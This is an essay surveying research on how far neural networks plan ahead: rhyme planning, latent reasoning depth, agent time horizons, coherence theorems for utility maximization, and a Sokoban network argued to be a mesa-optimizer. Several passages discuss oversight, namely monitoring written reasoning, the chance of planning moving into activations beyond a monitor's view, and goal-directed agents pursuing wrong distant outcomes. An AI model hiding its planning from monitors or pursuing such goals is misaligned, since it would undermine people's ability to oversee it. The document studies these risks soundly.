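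These features also influenced the words in between by promoting comparisons, which led to the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the features, the model chose a transition that suited another rhyme, "habit". The researchers also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. It often rebuilt the whole line to fit that word. After a first line about moonlight, adding "green" produced a line about a meadow. These results satisfy both conditions, over a distance of about seven words.

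Hanna and Ameisen did not find the same ability in the Qwen-3 models. When they had the models complete 985 couplets, the largest produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, but it began most second lines with little sign of a plan. Near the end of the line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active and directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it picked up the sound it had to match.

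To test for planning, the researchers replaced the features for the original rhyme with those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so they plan forward. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the new lines and checked whether the remaining words made the new rhyme easier to complete than the words of the original line did. The models were equally likely to produce the new rhyme in both cases.

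Researchers found some signs of planning a few words ahead. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for "night" sometimes became active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated features like this in ordinary stories, the larger models produced a whole phrase leading up to the word in only a small share of cases.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pre-training does little to encourage backward planning. The model predicts each word of a text somebody else wrote, so even if it fails to prepare for a word, the text supplies the correct preparation. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own words, so poor preparation can make its later words worse, which could encourage more planning. If so, results for models trained mainly on existing text may understate how much planning later training can produce.

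### A rhyme that is present but unused

The contrast between Haiku and Qwen-3 leaves open how common such planning is. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for it in 14 models from three open families (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3), the largest with 70 billion parameters. The rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average. Probes at the line break could often predict that word, and in each family their advantage over probes at later words was clearest in the largest model. In ordinary text, probes that looked eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency.

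They then tested whether the models used this information by activation patching, replacing the activations at the line break with those from a poem that required a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme. In the other 13 models, the patch had almost no effect. Those models still relied directly on the last word of the first line, even though a probe could detect the rhyme at the line break in several of them.

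In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads do most of the copying of the rhyme to the line break. Replacing only what these heads had copied from the last word switched the rhyme in 57% of completions, while doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect. These estimates are rough because the patching experiments used only five pairs of poems.

The result shows why decoding is not enough, but it does not show that Gemma plans as Haiku does. Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, so the line break might store only a sound to match and not a particular word. They also measured how the line ended, not whether the words before it prepared for that ending. Their test covers forward planning, but whether Gemma meets the backward half of the definition remains open.

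### How many steps fit into one forward pass

Rhymes show how far ahead in a text a model can plan, but not how many dependent steps it can work through before it answers. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured the number of steps with a puzzle about paths. Several branches of equal length lead out from a central point. The model sees a shuffled list of the links and the end point of one branch, and must name the first point on that branch.

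Suppose the branches are

centre – 4 – 9 – 2

centre – 7 – 1 – 5

centre – 3 – 8 – 6

and the target is 5. The answer is 7, and nothing near the centre gives it away, because all three branches look alike. A solver has to find that 5 is linked to 1, and then that 1 is linked to 7. The study counts this as a depth of three, one for each link between the centre and the target. A model that guesses among the three branches is right a third of the time.

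The models had to answer without writing any intermediate steps. Each model was trained at a single depth, with feedback only on whether its final answer was right. The table gives the greatest depth at which the models did better than chance.

| Model and setting | Greatest depth |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B after training on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 without examples | 5 |
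| GPT-5.4 with worked examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Best result at depths beyond those used in training | 8 |
| Models trained to write out the steps | 20, the most tried |

The small transformer has 1.6 million parameters, so an enormous increase in scale added only a few steps. Larger models were much better at handling more branches, but could not handle much longer ones. A model counts as reaching a depth if its results are reliably above chance for even one number of branches, so the seven steps reached by the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 do not mean that it usually solves puzzles of that depth. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis could not train GPT-5.4 on the task, so they treat seven as a lower bound. They predict from the models they tested that the limit probably won't suddenly disappear in stronger ones.

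The limit seems to come mostly from discovering the method. Models trained on depths of six, seven or eight never did better than guessing, while models trained on shallower puzzles could solve some at those depths. At first, a model receives no useful signal unless it gets the whole chain right, and it is unlikely to find a long chain by chance. In earlier research, small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long puzzles learned to handle at least 15 steps in one forward pass. A transformer can therefore carry out a much longer latent plan than it discovers by itself under this kind of training.

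Training on written reasoning can also help a model plan further ahead internally. When the researchers taught the small transformer to write out its steps and then gradually removed them, it solved two-branch puzzles perfectly up to a depth of six, twice the depth it had reached before. The method worked less well with more branches. What a model can do internally and what it must write down thus depend partly on how people train it.

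### A short horizon during written reasoning

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They may compute the whole solution before they start writing, or they may work it out as they go. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations at each point in the reasoning to predict the final answer, the next few tokens and the length of the reasoning. They used Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they had trained with reinforcement learning on the tasks they studied.

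In one task, the models go through a list and count how often a certain digit occurs, to determine whether the total is even or odd. In the smaller model, the probe's probability for the correct answer stayed at about 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then jumped to 97%. On general knowledge questions, the probe often detected an early guess, but it was less accurate than the answer the model gave when it had to reply at once. The probe's top five guesses for a future token included the correct one more than half the time only up to two steps ahead, except in tasks with a very regular pattern. The length of the reasoning was also mostly unpredictable, unless it could be inferred from the length of the question.

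Xu, Yu and colleagues conclude that the models have a "myopic" horizon. Their study gives strong evidence that the models have not solved these problems before they start writing, but weaker evidence that they have no plan, because a plan can specify a procedure without containing its result. For example, a person counting the digits in a list doesn't know the total until the end, but does know to look at the next digit. The study also relied on probes alone, which may miss information stored in a form they cannot read or find information the model doesn't use.

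### From one forward pass to an agent

These limits apply to the planning a model does internally, before it writes the next token or the next few tokens. An AI agent repeats that process thousands of times. It can write a plan, carry out the first part, read the results, and return to the plan later. Each forward pass may need to look only a short way ahead, because the text and files the agent has written contain the rest of the plan.

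In the path puzzle, models that had to answer immediately reached a depth of seven or eight, while models that wrote out the steps reached 20 after very little training. To write each new step, a model only has to look up one link from the point it just wrote down, so no single pass has to follow much of the long chain.

The same applies to practical work. An agent fixing a fault in a large program might write a list of steps: reproduce the fault, find the cause, change the code, run the tests. Hours later, it can read the third step and continue from there, so no single forward pass has to represent all the edits in advance. The agent also doesn't have to foresee a failed test, because it can revise the list when one occurs.

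METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task AI agents can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's earlier results showed the horizon doubling every four months, or growing eightfold each year. The update added tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

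An agent can therefore have a long planning horizon even if the language model it is built from has a short one. A forward pass may prepare for a word or two, occasionally for a line of verse, or follow a handful of links, but the agent can keep working towards one result over thousands of passes. Anyone who argues that trained networks are bounded tools because they plan only a few steps ahead has to specify whether they mean the forward pass or the agent. An argument based on the forward pass does not cover plans that the agent writes down and follows.

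Written plans have the advantage that the people overseeing these systems can read them. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis take the depth ceiling as support for monitoring a model's written reasoning, since a model that cannot work out a complicated scheme internally would have to do so in text. This case for monitoring would weaken if training moved more of the planning back into the activations, as it did for their small transformer.

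### Why task length does not measure how far a plan reaches

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not by how far ahead an agent plans while doing them. A long task can require less planning than a short one. Correcting 500 unrelated spelling mistakes may take a person hours, but each can be corrected without thinking about the next. A chess player may find a sacrifice in under a minute by looking five moves ahead.

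Greater reliability can also lengthen the time horizon without any change in planning. Imagine a task made up of n separate steps, where the agent completes each with probability p and one failure ruins the whole. The agent succeeds half the time when

pⁿ = 0.5, or n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.5%, it has about the same chance of completing 138. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can complete, even though it still considers only one step at a time. Real agents can also notice and repair mistakes, which lets them complete even longer tasks without planning further ahead.

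Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that took 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length, so progress from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) examined uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the trend is more trustworthy than any particular horizon.

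The kind of task also matters. METR measures its horizon on tasks whose results can be checked, which lets an agent replace some foresight with trial and error. The new evaluation also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that in one of them, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Choosing a good research question is an early decision whose consequences appear late, and the models did much worse at it than their performance on long coding tasks would suggest.

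An agent that works for many hours may well still choose its first actions with the last ones in mind, and a written plan makes that easy. Researchers could test this by applying the idea of backward planning to whole tasks. They could change a requirement that matters only in the final hour and see whether the agent acts differently in the first hour. If it does, its plan reaches at least that far. But an agent could achieve an equally long time horizon by making the same early choices regardless of the requirement and dealing with it only when it comes up.

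## Whether planning ahead implies maximizing a utility function

An agent that chooses its first actions to bring about a distant result does part of what an expected utility maximizer does. The revival argument also requires the planner to rank distant outcomes consistently, so that one utility function describes its choices. Alignment researchers have long argued that any sufficiently capable agent will rank outcomes this way, usually starting from the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem of the 1940s.

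### The theorem and its four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, asked when a single utility function describes an agent's preferences between gambles. They called a gamble a lottery, meaning a set of outcomes with a probability for each. A certain outcome is a lottery with a probability of 1. Their theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X, or both.
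- Transitivity: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance p of Y (and otherwise Z), whatever Z is.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

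An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value is always higher for the lottery the agent prefers.

The utilities come from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday to a day off and a day off to a working day. We assign the holiday a utility of 1 and the working day a utility of 0. We then offer the agent a choice between a day off for certain and a gamble that gives the holiday with probability p and a working day otherwise. If the agent is indifferent when p is 0.6, the day off has a utility of 0.6. By independence, the agent is also indifferent to replacing the day off with this gamble inside any other gamble. A coin flip between a day off and a working day is therefore as good as a 30% chance of the holiday and a 70% chance of a working day, so its utility is 0.3.

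People often violate independence, most famously in the Allais paradox. Many would rather have $1 million for certain than a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two pairs differ only in an 89% chance that both options in a pair share, which yields $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. No utility function over amounts of money gives the preferred option the higher expected utility in both pairs.

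### Why capable agents are supposed to satisfy the axioms

The theorem by itself gives an agent no reason to satisfy the axioms. The usual argument for satisfying them is that violating them is wasteful. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, about a traveller who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. The traveller pays three fares to get back to the start and ends up poorer, as would any agent with circular preferences. A series of offers that takes an agent's money in this way is called a money pump.

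The traveller's strategy is dominated, which means that another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The first premise of the coherence argument is that an agent that no utility function describes will sometimes follow dominated strategies. The second is that a sufficiently capable agent will not, because it would notice the waste and stop. The conclusion is that a sufficiently capable agent will choose as if it maximized expected utility.

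### Every behaviour maximizes something

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objected that this conclusion is almost empty. Take any policy, such as that of a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let h be the history of the world so far and a an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot's policy chooses a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The robot collects 100 points over 100 steps, and it would lose one point if it made a single different movement. This harmless robot maximizes its utility function perfectly. We can construct a utility function in the same way for every possible policy, so knowing that a system maximizes some utility function does not help predict what it will do.

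The construction works because it treats whole histories as outcomes. Even the traveller may then be consistent, if they wanted a tour of the Bay Area. If only the final location counts, the traveller paid three fares for nothing. Shah agrees that expected utility theory has more content when outcomes are states of the world at a particular time, but sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function will be about such states.

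Shah argues against inferring that a system has goals from the fact that it is intelligent. An agent could predict the world very accurately without its predictions affecting its actions. The chess network Leela is partly like this when its last layers override its look-ahead. Shah makes an exception for systems that maximize an explicitly represented utility function. Such a function would have to be fairly simple, and simple functions are more likely to produce behaviour that people would recognize as pursuing a goal. The exception would probably cover mesa-optimizers, which have an explicit objective by definition.

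### Preferences on the inside

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function but thinks coherence still matters, because it can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without making any kind impossible. A system is coherent only if its behaviour fits the preferences and beliefs it actually has, so an observer can't make it coherent by inventing a utility function for it.

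Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is more likely to drive off eventually, once the couple settles the argument.

Another example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 instead of $5 and can't attend the morning classes. If the program prefers better memberships and lower prices but weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change, even though one can invent a utility function that favours exactly this sequence.

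The pressure to change can come from the agent itself, from the people or training process that produce it, or from competition with agents that waste less. Grace expects this pressure to make the agent's existing preferences more consistent. An agent that sometimes values a red ball at 10 blue ones and sometimes at 15 will probably settle on something like 12. It is unlikely to come to prefer one elaborate sequence of trades. Grace also expects coherence to make agents more goal-directed on average, because an agent that no longer works against itself pursues its goals more effectively.

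Grace calls this a force but does not claim to know how strong it is. Humans still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years. If a system has nothing like preferences, only tendencies to behave in certain ways, the argument may not apply to it directly, but its makers could still have a reason to change it. For example, if you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your assistant buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the assistant may be consistent, but the two of you together have wasted money.

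This reply makes interpretability important, because researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a system has the preferences Grace describes. They would have to look inside a network for parts that favour certain outcomes across a range of situations. They would also have to find out what those parts rank, because a network that ranks routes through a puzzle inconsistently has a different problem from one that ranks finished puzzles inconsistently.

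Even if we find a conflict, something must also be able to resolve it. When Leela's two outputs disagree about a move, they resemble the couple who cannot agree. But Leela's weights do not change while it plays, so the network cannot permanently reconcile them. Any lasting pressure to reconcile the outputs has to come from the people who train the next version.

### A theorem about final states

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, answer Shah's objection without looking inside the agent. They require its utility to depend only on the final state of the world. In their setting, the agent always knows the current state, and each action leads to a definite next state.

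Imagine a robot in a house with a kitchen, a hall and a study. At each step it can stay where it is or go to either of the other rooms. Suppose that its policy is always to stay. A robot that starts in the kitchen could have finished in any room, so if staying is optimal, no room can be worth more than the kitchen:

V(kitchen) ≥ V(hall) and V(kitchen) ≥ V(study)

A robot that starts in the hall also stays there, so no room can be worth more than the hall, and the same reasoning applies to the study. These conditions can all hold only if the three rooms are worth the same. If the kitchen were worth 3, the hall 2 and the study 1, a robot that stayed in the study would get 1 when it could have had 3.

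Other policies allow more interesting values:

| Policy | Final values for which it is optimal |
|---|---|
| Always stay | All three rooms are equally good |
| Always go to the kitchen | The kitchen is at least as good as the other rooms |
| Go from the hall to the kitchen, otherwise stay | The kitchen and study are equally good, and the hall is no better |

The general proof extends this reasoning to any number of states and steps. V(S, t) is the best final value the agent can reach from state S at time t.

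1. Start with the values of the final states and work backwards. V(S, t) equals the highest V(S′, t + 1) among the states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step.
2. A policy is optimal if, and only if, it always moves to a reachable state with the highest V.
3. Suppose the agent can reach both A and B from two different states, and moves to A from one of them and to B from the other. If the policy is optimal, A must be at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A. So V(A, t) = V(B, t).
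4. Follow the policy from A and from B to the final states where it ends up. An optimal policy reaches the best final state available, so those two final states must also have equal values.
5. These ties form chains. If X ties with Y and Y with Z, then X ties with Z. If such chains connect all the final states, the policy can be optimal only if every final state is equally good. In that case every other policy is optimal too.

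The converse also holds. If the ties do not connect all the final states, we can group together the states that tie. The policy's choices between groups cannot form a cycle, because a cycle would produce another tie. We can therefore number the groups from worst to best, and the policy is optimal if those numbers are the utilities. So some policies are incompatible with caring about the final state at all, and we can identify them by their inconsistent choices. The proof does not involve trades or anyone trying to exploit the agent.

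### Why distance matters

The theorem assumes that only the final outcome counts. Suppose the rooms are worth 3, 2 and 1 as before, but the robot also earns 5 points each time it stays put. With two steps left, a robot that stays in the study gets 5 + 5 + 1 = 11. If it goes to the kitchen and stays there, it gets 0 + 5 + 3 = 8. Staying in the study is now optimal, even though the rooms differ in value.

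The same method makes any policy optimal by rewarding the policy's action at each step with more than the agent could gain later by acting differently. This is essentially Shah's construction. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a utility function can describe an incoherent system only if the function is mostly about things close to the system's present choices. They compare this to physics, where any electric field can be produced by some arrangement of charges, but the possible fields are much more limited in regions without charges. Likewise, coherence is a real constraint only on systems that act now to influence something far away.

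The result does not require perfect optimization. In the approximate version, if a system chooses inconsistently between two states, their values differ by at most some small amount ε. If the stay-put robot always finishes within 0.5 of the best possible value, the best and worst rooms differ by at most 0.5. But if ten approximate ties connect two final states, the differences can add up to 10ε, so the approximate version only weakly constrains the values of a system with many small inconsistencies.

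Uncertainty is a more serious limit. Wentworth and Lorell say that their proof fails completely if the agent does not know which state it is in, because it no longer makes sense to give each earlier state a single value. An agent might also use the state to store information for later. For example, the Sokoban network's pacing looks like pure waste if the state is only the board, but it does change a state that also includes the network's memory, because the plan improves while the network paces. Whether a policy looks consistent can therefore depend on what the observer counts as part of the state.

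The theorem also assumes that the agent has a utility function over final states, which a commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* said begs the question. Coherence theorems normally start with preferences and derive the utility function. The reply was that a system can make and carry out long-term plans only if it behaves approximately as though it maximized a utility function over distant things. The commenter agreed that long-range planners are more worrying but still saw a large gap between having some preferences about a resource and being a "hardcore optimizer" of it.

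I think the reader is right that a gap remains.

Wentworth and Lorell identify policies that no distant goal could justify, but they do not show that a system that can plan will avoid them.

### A money pump for incomplete preferences

In 2023 Elliott Thornley challenged the coherence argument by checking the theorems its defenders cite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley concluded that no theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility or risk following dominated strategies. Only money-pump arguments support that claim, and they rest on assumptions about how agents would act.

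Thornley's main doubt is about completeness. An agent may have no preference between two things because it is indifferent, or because it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. If it is indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one makes it prefer that pot. If it has a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may still leave it with no preference. Completeness rules out preferential gaps.

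The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with gaps in their preferences. Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar. Someone offers it the album for both, and the agent may accept, since it does not prefer what it has. Someone then offers it the egg alone for the album, and the agent may accept that too. It ends up with only the egg, though it could have kept the dollar as well.

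No utility function over these possessions allows both trades. One trade requires the album to be worth at least as much as the egg with the dollar, and the other requires the egg alone to be worth at least as much as the album. The egg alone would then be worth at least as much as the egg with the dollar, but the agent prefers the egg with the dollar.

However, the agent doesn't have to make both trades. Thornley proposes that it never choose an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the agent refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. It does not consider the album worse than what it started with, so it has lost nothing by its own standards, even though it still has the gap and no utility function.

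Thornley shows that this policy can never force the agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can use backward induction. Backward induction means working out what it would choose at the last decision, then using that to make the decision before it, and so on back to the present.

Suppose the agent turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. The policy conflicts with the agent's preferences only if it rules out B for being worse than A and leaves the agent with C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C is then also worse than A. But an agent that looked ahead would have seen that turning down A led only to worse options, so it would have kept A and avoided the conflict.

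The result also matters for the other axioms. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. If agents can safely have gaps in their preferences, those arguments do not apply to such agents.

### Can planning protect an agent that is not a utility maximizer?

Backward induction is a form of look-ahead, so the ability to plan might protect an agent from exploitation without making it a utility maximizer. That would count against the revival argument. But Thornley's argument concerns idealized agents that know every offer in advance, and extending it to trained networks would need separate justification.

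Some of the protection comes from memory. To refuse the egg alone, the agent only has to remember that it gave up the egg and the dollar. Looking ahead prevents a different mistake. Suppose the agent gives them up, then finds that the album is no longer available and it must choose between the egg alone and a damaged egg. Both are worse than what it had, so no rule about past options can help. The agent needed to foresee this before the first trade. An agent that looks two trades ahead can avoid a loss that occurs on the second trade, but not necessarily one that occurs on the fifth.

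Planning also changes what an agent's preferences imply about its next action. *a confusion about preference orderings* describes an agent that prefers A to B but likes C best, and can reach C from A only by going through B. If the agent accepts only immediate improvements, it stays at A. If it plans even a little, it moves to B to reach C. Someone who watched only the first move might conclude that the agent prefers B to A, so an observer has to look at where a planner ends up before calling it inconsistent.

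The protection does not extend to circular preferences. Suppose Omohundro's traveller now has perfect foresight. The traveller can pay a small fee to go to San Francisco immediately, or wait. After waiting, the traveller can go to San Jose for free or wait again. After a second wait, the traveller chooses between San Francisco and Oakland, both free.

At the last choice, the traveller would pick Oakland. Knowing this, the traveller would choose San Jose at the step before, because they prefer San Jose to Oakland. Waiting at the start therefore leads to San Jose, and the traveller prefers San Francisco to San Jose even with the fee. So although each step of the reasoning is correct, the traveller ends up with a dominated result, paying to go to San Francisco when it was available for free at the end.

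The inference therefore holds for agents with gaps in their preferences, if they have enough memory and foresight, but not for planners in general. This weakens the case for expecting capable planners to become utility maximizers. If an agent with gaps can avoid dominated strategies, it can avoid waste without closing the gaps, and the force that Grace describes may not act on them. Some other process could still remove the gaps, such as training that rewards the system for having a fixed choice between every pair of outcomes.

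### Coherence as a product of training

Eliezer Yudkowsky presented a different argument for coherence, one that starts from training, in a written conversation with another alignment researcher, Ngo, in September 2021. Suppose an agent trades five apples for something on Monday, exchanges it for two oranges on Tuesday and then trades the oranges for four apples, losing one apple overall. To the extent that training removes habits like this, the parts of the agent come to work together. Yudkowsky called the result an "imperfect bounded shadow" of a larger structure, utility maximization.

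On this view, the agent needs no explicit utility function. Yudkowsky compared this to arithmetic, where a long chain of correct reasoning about numbers ends in a true statement about numbers, although nobody checks each step against every number. Each step follows local rules, and together the steps agree with something much larger than the mind that carries them out. He saw the same kind of coherence in a cat that crosses a room without tripping over itself.

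Richard Ngo asked why a system couldn't plan without pursuing outcomes, given that the visual cortex recognizes objects without pursuing outcomes. Yudkowsky replied that a plan is by nature a path to an outcome. Ngo then distinguished a system that works out plans for hypothetical situations from an agent that tries to achieve goals in its own situation. Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction made sense and that the hypothetical planner might be somewhat safer. But anyone could make it dangerous without changing its internals, by giving it a description of the real world and carrying out the plan it produced.

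This exchange matters for the bounded-tool view because a planner can be a tool in Ngo's sense and still supply most of what makes an agent dangerous. It does not settle whether the planner has a consistent ranking of outcomes of its own. If people supply a new goal for each problem, the planner may produce excellent plans for goals that have nothing to do with one another.

Yudkowsky's argument also depends on what training can detect. Training can discourage the apple trades if it evaluates the agent after Tuesday. If it evaluates Monday and Tuesday separately, and each trade looks acceptable on its own, the loss never affects the agent's reward. Ngo described an agent of this kind, which is trained on scientific experiments lasting hours or days and forgets what it is doing after a week or a month. Yudkowsky answered that abilities can extend beyond the training range, and mentioned a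 language model that was trained on about 380 tokens at a time but could handle about 4,000. This example is a reason not to assume that coherence stops exactly where training did, although handling more text is not the same as ranking later outcomes consistently.

A reply under Shah's essay applies the same reasoning to preferences over whole histories. It argues that reinforcement learning usually rewards later results and so penalizes strategies that go round in circles, which means training would eliminate an agent that prefers them. Another reader answered that this is a good argument, but that it adds a premise the coherence argument leaves out, that the agent cares about outcomes. This premise is about how people train AI systems, and it could be true of only some of them.

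### What follows for short and long horizons

Coherence only weakly constrains a planner with a short horizon. If its plans extend only to the end of a puzzle or a line of verse, a utility function over nearby events can describe almost anything it does. It may rank routes consistently within each puzzle but have no preferences about what happens afterwards. *Chess bots do not have goals* (2026) similarly argues that a chess program isn't trying to win in the ordinary sense. It does not set traps for weaker opponents or look for more games to win. It can be good at finding moves without having any preferences about the world outside the board.

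Long horizons make the constraint stronger if the system steers towards a distant result. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* uses "wanting" for behaviour in which a system keeps returning to a target whatever obstacles it meets, and makes no claim about what happens inside the system. People might say a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples. A system that reaches the same distant result from many starting points makes choices that consistently favour that result, which is what Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires.

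One test is to change a system's starting point or put obstacles in its way and see whether it still reaches the same result. A system that passed would have a consistent preference for at least some distant outcomes. The length of the tasks a system completes is weaker evidence of such a preference.

Even this would not reveal a complete utility function. The robot that always goes to the kitchen is coherent, but its choices do not reveal whether it prefers the hall or the study. Likewise, a coding agent that always gets its tests to pass may have no preference among the many programs that would pass them, or about anything that happens after the tests. But the old worry about coherent agents does not require a complete ranking. An agent that effectively pursues one distant outcome can do harm if that outcome is slightly wrong, even if it has no settled preferences among the others.

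## What the planners found so far actually prefer

Whether the old worry about coherence applies to the known planners depends on which outcomes they rank. Researchers can trace how the Sokoban network chooses between plans, from its weights to its move, but they mostly have to infer language models' preferences from the models' answers, choices and mistakes.

### How the Sokoban network evaluates a path

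In reinforcement learning, a Q function gives the future reward a system can expect from taking a given action in a given state. The network's path channels, which store its planned moves, have a similar form, with a number for each square and direction. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the channels also function partly like a Q function. Values spread along a path from targets and obstacles, so the value at a box reflects what lies further along the route and determines which of the competing routes the network chooses.

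However, these values do not measure reward. Suppose a box can reach a target by a route of 6 pushes or one of 10. The target is worth 1 and each step costs 0.1, so if we ignore the rest of the level, the routes are worth

6 pushes: 1 − 0.6 = 0.4

10 pushes: 1 − 1.0 = 0

An accurate Q function would show this difference of 0.4 at the box, and its values would rise by 0.1 with each push towards the target. The path channels don't show this pattern because their values don't include the cost of a step.

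The network still usually takes the shorter route, because that route connects first. Suppose each route starts with one active square at the box and one at the target, and each update adds a square at both ends. The 6-push route is complete after two updates, while the 10-push route needs four. By then the shorter route has had two updates to strengthen itself and suppress the longer one. The network can therefore favor short routes without comparing their lengths.

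It also tends to choose down over right when two routes are otherwise equal, though the reward favours neither.

### Making the network take the longer route

If timing decides which route the network takes, a head start should let a longer route win. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They wrote both routes into the network's memory, leaving out two squares of each. Both routes then reached the target, but the longer one arrived with higher activation and the network chose it. When they left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter, the shorter route won.

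The network took the longer route, which earns 0.6 less reward, although the shorter one was just as close to completion. Something similar could happen in ordinary play if moving one box opened a shortcut for another after the network had nearly finished planning a longer route.

The network may still have information about the length of its plan. One of its outputs estimates the reward still to come, and Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably does this by counting the active squares in the path channels. If they are right, the network uses the length of its plan to predict its reward but not to choose the plan. Similarly, the chess network Leela's estimate of who will win often conflicts with its choice of move.

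Training did not remove this shortcut. The competition between directions appeared after about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the total, and the rest of training strengthened it without changing its basic form. Yudkowsky argued that training removes wasteful habits and so makes systems more coherent. In Sokoban, the route that connects first is usually the shortest, so choosing it wastes little, and training put little pressure on the network to compare route lengths explicitly instead.

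### Does this settle whether mesa-optimizers exist?

Before this analysis, one of its authors, Garriga-Alonso, wrote in *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks* that the team hoped to find candidate plans inside the network, along with evaluations of how well each would serve the network's objectives. Researchers could then read the evaluations with probes, which would give them an empirical test for mesa-optimizers.

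Taufeeque and colleagues now say their work establishes that "agentic mesa-optimizers exist". "Agentic" distinguishes this claim from an earlier one about transformers that fit a regression line to the examples in their input. Those transformers may optimize something internally, but they do not act in an environment. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

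Their case rests on four components that they expect any search algorithm to have: a way to represent states, a model of which states can follow, a rule for what to explore next, and a value function for choosing among the plans it finds. The path channels and extension kernels supply the first two. The tendency to continue straight ahead helps determine what the network explores. The value function is the least convincing match, because the Sokoban network compares activations at a single square, while the search algorithm A* compares the total lengths of paths.

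The network also does not separate a plan from its evaluation, although Garriga-Alonso's hypothesis suggested it might. The number that represents "push down here" is also the score for that move. Whether this makes the network a mesa-optimizer depends on how strictly we read the 2019 definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. The network represents the targets explicitly and builds its paths from them, which may be enough. A stricter reading would require a function that scores complete plans, and nobody has found one in the network.

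On the looser reading, the network is also a small example of the gap that Hubinger and colleagues warned about, because its internal criterion omits a penalty that the training reward includes. Taufeeque and colleagues rightly call this difference benign, since it adds at most a few steps.

### A criterion is not yet a utility function

When the researchers released their network in 2024, a reader of the announcement commented that it seemed to plan and optimize, but that it was unclear whether it would behave as a utility maximizer. The later analysis supports this caution. It shows that the network has an internal criterion for choosing among plans, which is the second claim in the revival argument, but it does not establish the third claim, that this criterion ranks distant outcomes coherently.

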